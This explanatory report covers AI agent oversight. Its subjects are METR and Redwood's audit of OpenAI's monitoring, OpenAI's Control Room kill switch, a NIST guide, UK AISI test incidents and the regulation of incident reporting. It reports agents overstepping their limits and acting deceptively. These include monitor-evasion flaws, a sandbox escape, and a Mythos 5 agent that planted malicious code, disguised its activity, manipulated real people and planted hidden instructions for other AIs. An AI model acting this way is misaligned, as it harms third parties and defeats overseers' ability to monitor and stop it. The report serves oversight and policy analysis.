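From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI to test how much agent activity its internal monitoring system covered and whether an agent could evade it. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that about 75% to 94% of certain internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. The estimate applies to agents running models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5.

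A monitor may miss activity in a session it is meant to cover, because a setting could switch it off or some of the agent's actions might never reach it. The researchers found two settings that could disable monitoring for new agents, and a flaw that could have let an agent keep hundreds of its recent actions from the monitor. They also found a way for coding agents to escape their restrictions and use all of a user's permissions. An agent could have done these things in principle, but the published findings do not show that any did.

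A monitor can also read a breach and fail to recognise it. Let e be the share of traffic that is eligible, m the share of eligible traffic that reaches the monitor, and d the share of breaches there that the monitor detects. If breaches are spread evenly across the traffic, the share it catches is:

e × m × d

If m is 95%, d is 90% and e falls within METR's range, the monitor would catch between 64% and 80% of breaches. That share would be lower if breaches were more common in the traffic the monitor did not cover.

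IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI had earlier said less than 0.1% of traffic was outside its monitoring. That claim concerned OpenAI's internal coding agents and dates from a different time than METR's estimate, so the estimate does not directly refute it. Both figures would be easier to interpret if OpenAI published how it decides what to count.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the audit assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and that OpenAI was already expanding coverage while the researchers worked. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not say independently what it had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers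 have not verified this.

### Detection time and stopping time

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models found a gap in its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

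OpenAI announced a new shutdown system, Control Room, in November. It stops a model's output no more than 35 seconds after receiving an order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes how it works:

1. A researcher registers a job and receives an identifier. If the job uses a model as an agent, it also needs an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
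3. If a person or a monitor has ordered the job to stop, the software refuses the request.

The job cannot keep the model running by ignoring the order to stop, because the model's output comes from software outside the job. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because that software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. If Control Room fails, the system blocks every request until Control Room recovers, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* in The Insider. OpenAI applied this default-deny rule first to its most advanced research and planned to extend it to the rest.

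The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the response. The total time an agent can keep acting after a breach begins is:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

An agent that takes one action every five seconds could take seven more actions in 35 seconds, 360 in the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives staff to rule out a false alarm, and 1,800 in two and a half hours. A faster stopping mechanism would have saved almost none of the eight days that passed in July between the agents' entry into Hugging Face's systems and the alert that led OpenAI to them. At the same pace, an agent could take about 138,000 actions in eight days.

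Some breaches go unnoticed for much longer. According to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, 72 days passed before anyone noticed the false tip that one of Anthropic's models had sent to the police.

Control Room also cannot undo what an agent has already done. It cuts off the model's output, but the research process around it may continue, so a program the agent has already started could keep deleting files. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often Control Room has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. Control Room covers OpenAI's research, so an operator that uses the company's models in its own business would need a separate way to cut off an agent's access.

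### The NIST, NSA and CISA guide

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The guide calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, the term that US agencies now have to use under a September executive order. The practices fall into five stages, which The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes:

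- To prepare, operators limit each agent's access to what its task needs and allow network connections only to listed destinations. Outside auditors examine the controls.
- To detect breaches, they define each agent's permitted actions and plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gone beyond them. They also attack their own monitors to find weaknesses.
- To respond, they decide in advance when to shut an agent down, including when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. They preserve the evidence.
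- To recover, they confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting the agent.
- To report, they meet any legal duties and voluntarily share details of incidents and near-misses.

The recovery stage addresses OpenAI's mistake of 7 July most directly. The agencies also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the level of risk before a run starts or resumes, so someone would have to tell them about a message board. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that operators should design controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them.

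The guide defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. An action that results from an attacker's planted command counts as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. This helps investigators separate a model's own conduct from an attack. But attacks are also a large source of unintended behaviour, so an operator's permit checks need to cover both.

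The Mitiga executive also objects that the guide offers little to organisations that an agent attacks from outside. These organisations cannot read the agent's reasoning or stop its run, so they depend on their own account and access logs. Mitiga stands to gain from security spending, but the July incident supports the point. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

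### What US banks have changed

Several large and mid-sized US banks examined their own AI agents after the Hugging Face break-in, according to *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (Business Standard, 2026), a Reuters report that relies mainly on unnamed sources. The banks now limit which systems an agent can reach, how long it can run and how much work it can do. They isolate test environments from daily operations and keep passwords and activity records out of agents' reach. One source described records showing which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it.

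The banks are also studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials. Without such detection, a bank's log would attribute the agent's actions to the employee, and checking the log against the agent's permit would reveal nothing wrong.

No bank had suffered an incident of this kind by late November, according to the report, but that is little evidence that the new controls work. They were only weeks or months old, some existed before July, and the banks have published no test results.

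The banks are reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had started. They are also testing backup procedures for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. An operator without these backups would have a strong reason to leave a suspect agent running while staff investigated.

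## How do regulators and outside evaluators check?

Regulators check AI systems mainly by requiring companies to report serious accidents, demanding documents and fining companies that break the rules. Outside evaluators test a system directly, usually with the developer's consent. Most reporting duties begin only after an injury or serious damage, so a regulator may never hear about an agent that went beyond its permitted use without causing measurable harm.

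| Instrument | What an outsider sees | When | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Details of crashes that involved automated driving | Within five days for serious crashes, monthly for minor ones | Civil penalties for failing to report; a defect investigation |
| EU serious-incident report | The developer's account of serious harm linked to a high-risk system | Within 2 to 15 days, once the high-risk rules apply | Correction, withdrawal or recall; fines |
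| European Commission inspection | Documents about a general-purpose model, and the model itself | On demand, since August 2026 | Fines; restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Independent audit | The developer's records and safety practices | At the times set by law or contract | Depends on that law or contract |
| Test by the UK's AI Security Institute | How a model behaves, sometimes with safeguards off | When the developer gives access | Publication, and changes that the developer chooses to make |

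### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has required reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The current rules are in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. They apply to the manufacturers and operators that the agency lists in an attachment.

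The order covers systems that do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person stays fully engaged. A company works through these steps:

1. It receives notice of a crash. A news report, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts, even if the company has not verified the facts.
2. It checks whether the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company therefore cannot leave out a crash because the system handed control to the driver just before impact.
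3. It reports within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For fully automated systems, a crash after which a vehicle needed towing also counts.
4. It reports less serious crashes of fully automated systems by the 15th of the following month, including any likely to have caused more than $1,000 of property damage.
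5. It updates a five-day report if it later learns something materially new.

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the top daily rate, penalties for one missing report would take more than 13 years to reach that maximum, while penalties for 50 would take about 100 days.

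NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but a company may ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. The last item matters most for checking compliance with a California permit, which limits a driverless car to that domain. NHTSA would know whether a car had crashed outside its approved conditions, but the public might not.

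The reports are also a poor basis for comparing companies. NHTSA warns on its data page that several companies may report the same crash and give different details. The reports include crashes but not the miles each fleet drove, so they aren't enough to calculate a crash rate.

According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the third version of the order "significantly eases" some of companies' reporting duties but keeps the basic structure, despite speculation that the government would repeal the order. The previous version gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. A few extra days can make a first report more accurate, but they also delay warning of a fault that affects a whole fleet.

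A driverless car that leaves its approved area without hitting anything does not trigger a report. NHTSA can still investigate, but it has to learn about the event some other way.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to:

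- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The developer must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law. The developer must then investigate and correct the fault. It may not change the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has informed the authority.

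This duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it takes effect on the same postponed dates as the EU's pre-market rules: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

The definition of a serious incident includes discrimination, which a crash report would not show. A recruitment program that unlawfully rejected women would qualify even if it worked as its developer intended. But the definition leaves out most overreach by agents. Summer Yue's lost emails would not count as serious harm to property, and the 30 hours of disruption at PocketOS might not either.

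California has a similar threshold in SB 53, its frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Developers have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to tell an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Some regulators want to hear about failures before they cause harm. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, said in October 2026 that its rules on major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Such a rule could affect many firms, since 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England had deployed agents, although the respondents do not represent the whole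 sector.

A near-miss is harder to define than a crash. If every blocked action counted, a bank would have to file a report each time the gateway blocked its agent. A workable rule might cover only cases in which an agent got past one control but another control, or luck, prevented the loss.

### What the European Commission can inspect

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. An investigation can go through several stages:

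1. The Commission asks the developer for documents, such as its test results and its assessment of serious risks.
2. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can also do this to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.
3. The developer must give the evaluators access, which can include the source code.
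4. The Commission can require the developer to comply with the rules or reduce a risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
5. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For one with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the limit would be €15 million. A developer can also be fined for refusing access to the model, so it cannot safely block evaluators to avoid an unfavourable result.

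These powers give the Commission far better access than a reporting duty does, because it does not have to rely on the developer's description of the model. However, the Commission does not approve models before release, and developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The rules apply to models that developers place on the EU market, so the Commission's powers over the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in are less certain than its powers over GPT-5.6 Sol.

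### Audits under state law

An audit can find weak controls before they lead to an incident. In the United States, states have moved ahead of Congress on audits. Illinois's SB 315 makes independent audits part of the state's rules for frontier developers.

Two California bills address who checks AI models. One of them, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify models. Developers of certified models would gain some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. This would encourage developers to submit their models, but it would also make it harder for people harmed by a carelessly certified model to win compensation.

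The 2025 text of AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. This addresses the conflict of interest that Lorica saw in credit rating agencies. A register makes a bad auditor easier to trace, but it does not remove the auditor's interest in keeping a client.

An audit can only judge a company against some standard. If the company writes its own safety rules, an auditor may confirm that it follows them without deciding whether they are strict enough. A more useful audit of an agent would compare a sample of logs with the agent's permit and try to get past the controls, as METR and Redwood Research did when they examined OpenAI's monitoring.

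### The UK institute's 122 runs

Mythos 5 attacked a GitHub project during an evaluation that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the attack in detail.

While comparing two simulated computer networks, AISI gave agents a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

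| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 11% to 35%. That range is too narrow because it assumes the runs were independent, but some runs affected others. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files.

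Most of the 19 actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's long effort to get malicious code into the GitHub project. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. It sent files and messages to real people to get them or their coding tools to run its code. It also planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find.

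A human maintainer refused the code. Another person suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people's vigilance.

### The conditions of the test

AISI had made the test permissive to measure the models' full abilities. It had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous security work. Because the internet access was part of the set-up, the agents did not break out of the sandbox.

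Other conditions were mistakes. In several runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge seem unsolvable within the intended scope. This probably increased the pressure to overstep, but some agents overstepped even with the instructions they needed.

AISI also had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access) or to keep their internet use within particular limits. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its agents had violated rules on internet access. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's account, in which the permit left the limits largely unstated.

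Nobody was monitoring the runs for out-of-scope actions as they happened. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July only because a general security tool detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now tightening network controls and adding live monitoring, and it plans an outside review by METR.

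Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day. The problem was therefore not limited to AISI's two networks.

### What the result shows about ordinary products

The test shows that a model can deceive real people to complete a task, even when nobody has asked it to, but not how often this happens in products. The models were not commercially available in the configurations AISI tested, and the institute saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

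A product with its normal classifiers on might have blocked the hacking challenge at the start. To measure how often unintended behaviour occurs in ordinary use, an evaluator would have to repeat the runs with the product's safeguards on and include everyday tasks such as booking travel or repairing a website.

The result is more relevant to customers with verified access to security models than to ordinary users, because these customers do authorised hacking with fewer refusals, which is closer to AISI's conditions. They have good reason to limit an agent's internet access to the systems in its scope instead of relying on the model to stay there.

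AISI also could not establish when the agent knew it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional exercise. For the project's maintainer, the attack was the same whatever the agent believed. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI still considered the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person.

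### The Australian Medicare case

AISI disclosed its incident a week after discovering it. The people concerned took much longer to learn of a case involving OpenAI and Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place in June 2026. OpenAI discovered it in August and notified the Australian government in September, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October.

At least two months therefore passed between the access and the notice to the government. A reporting deadline could have eliminated only part of that delay, because the deadlines in the EU's rules and NHTSA's order start when a company learns of an incident. Even a same-day deadline would have left the government uninformed until August.

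A regulator would have to require monitoring as well as reporting. A company that keeps poor logs may discover few incidents and so have little to report, while a more careful competitor appears to have a worse record. Regulators can reduce this problem by treating inadequate monitoring as a breach in itself.

The government also needed the information to respond to the intrusion. An agency that learns of an intrusion promptly can preserve its logs, change its passwords and find out whose records were at risk. Members of parliament can publicly question those involved at a hearing three or four months later, but by then it is too late for most of those steps.

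The comparison with AISI is limited because AISI was describing its own test, whereas a company reporting an intrusion into someone else's systems may need time to identify the owner and the affected data. That is a reason to allow a short first notice with details to follow, as NHTSA does with its updated reports.

Lau and colleagues report that once Democrats control both houses of the US Congress in January 2027, they plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The reworked FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, and a group of business leaders has called for a mandatory reporting system.

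### Who answers for an agent's act?

An AI agent cannot pay a fine or appear in court as a defendant, so a person or an organisation has to answer for what it does. In a case described in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a traveller that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own words, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

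How to check is less obvious when several companies are involved. The Business Times describes an example from a discussion paper by a working group in Singapore. A user tells her agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. The agent recognises that it would normally ask her first, but goes ahead because it assumes she is asleep and the class might fill up. The user didn't ask for the hack or the leak, and the model, tools, platform and server may all belong to different companies.

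Four UK regulators that work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) hold that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the FCA, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom set out this position in a joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). Poultney (2026), in *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*, likewise reports that organisations that deploy agents must still comply with existing law.

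Each regulator applies this within its own field:

- The CMA treats an agent's conduct towards consumers in the same way as an employee's. It can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for breaking consumer law, according to Black (2026), in *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers*.
- The FCA holds a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible even if another company supplied the agent. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* adds that the firm must show that it understands the agent's autonomy, risks and controls.
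- The ICO expects companies to be able to demonstrate at any time that they comply with data protection law. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, says that the office will publish guidance on agents in spring 2027.

A technology company may also need the FCA's authorisation. CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says* reports the regulator's warning that a company is not exempt just because it calls itself a technology provider. An assistant that explains a household's spending might not need authorisation at first, but could need it after an update lets it arrange loans.

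Holding the operator responsible makes sense because the operator chooses the task and what the agent can access. The shop with the refund agent could have set a lower limit or denied the agent access to its payment service. But the shop cannot retrain the model and may not know that the supplier has changed it. If only the operator is held responsible, the supplier has less reason to fix faults in the model, even though it is best placed to do so.

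Contracts can close part of this gap. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that lets an agent check order status but wants to assess separately whether it may request refunds. The contract should specify who can switch on such a feature. Otherwise a supplier's routine update could expand what the agent is allowed to do without the retailer's agreement.

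Investigators also need records that show which agent did what. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that some respondents in the DRCF's research on consumers and AI called for traceable logs of agents' actions. In the Singapore example, a log could show which agent broke into the server and whose account it was using, but it would not settle how legal blame should be divided.

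### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On 30 September 2026, an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers.

In an inquiry of this kind, the FTC can demand internal documents and testimony that an outside evaluator would not see. These could show what a company knew about an agent's behaviour and when, and the FTC could compare that with what the company told its customers. If a developer had advertised that its agent always asked before deleting files, but its logs recorded deletions made without asking, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive.

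The general ban has a weaker penalty than the UK's consumer law. For a first violation, the FTC usually seeks an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and the company can face civil penalties if it later breaks the order. Such an order can last for many years and require regular outside assessments, so it could work as a conditional permit even though US law requires no licence for the model. The inquiry is not a finding that any company broke the law.

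### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it has no legal force.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

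The table compares these checks with AISI's tests and with the Commission's legal powers.

| | Independence | Access | Publication | Power to stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | Public body that relies on developers' cooperation | Models, sometimes with safeguards off | AISI published its own account of the July incident | None; it can stop its own tests |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders who work in the company by agreement | Potentially the company's unreleased models and internal systems | Depends on the agreement | None in law |
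| Auditor under the accord | External, but part of a voluntary arrangement | Depends on the company | No legal duty | None in law |
| European Commission | Public authority | Documents and models, backed by fines | Subject to confidentiality rules | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

Evaluators embedded in a company could see more than other outsiders. A tester who receives a finished model cannot observe how staff respond to an alert during training. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI in June 2026 might have learned about the agents' message board and asked why the evaluation was continuing.

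Depending on a developer for access makes it harder for an evaluator to stay independent, because the evaluator may hesitate to publish something that could end that access. An access agreement would be more credible if it let the evaluator publish after a fixed delay, with redactions only for security secrets, and barred the company from ending access because of a critical finding.

The accord is even weaker as a check on a particular release. A company can appoint a good auditor and then ignore the advice, and no regulator can penalise it for breaking the accord. Public signatures make a broken promise easier to notice, which matters to companies that need the trust of customers and investors, but that pressure works only if the auditor's findings become public.

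A voluntary check can still stop a deployment if the company binds itself beforehand. For example, the company could require the evaluator's written agreement before giving a new model internet access. Its board could overrule the evaluator only if it published its reasons. This rule would be easier to introduce than a new law, but the company could repeal it just as easily.

### Enforcement so far

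The clearest penalty for a reporting failure involved Cruise, an automated vehicle company. Besides losing its California permits, Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its first reports on the San Francisco crash left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. It also had to submit a plan to improve its compliance with the crash-reporting order. The payment was small for a subsidiary of General Motors, but the case established that an incomplete report can be a violation even if the company files it on time.

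Action on personal agents has been milder. Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK in November 2026, after the four regulators had written to ministers about what they expected from such products. In the letter, which DRCF (2026) published on 16 November, the regulators asked companies to approach them early, meet the legal requirements before launch and assess later changes against those requirements.

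By 24 November, Meta had changed its consumer terms after talks with the CMA, according to Legal 500. The CMA said it would keep reviewing how Muse works in practice. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the ICO. This let the regulators influence the product within days of its launch, much faster than a formal investigation could have. The new terms do not change what the agent can technically do, so the monitoring arrangement will be useful only if Meta's reports include times when Muse acted without its users' permission.
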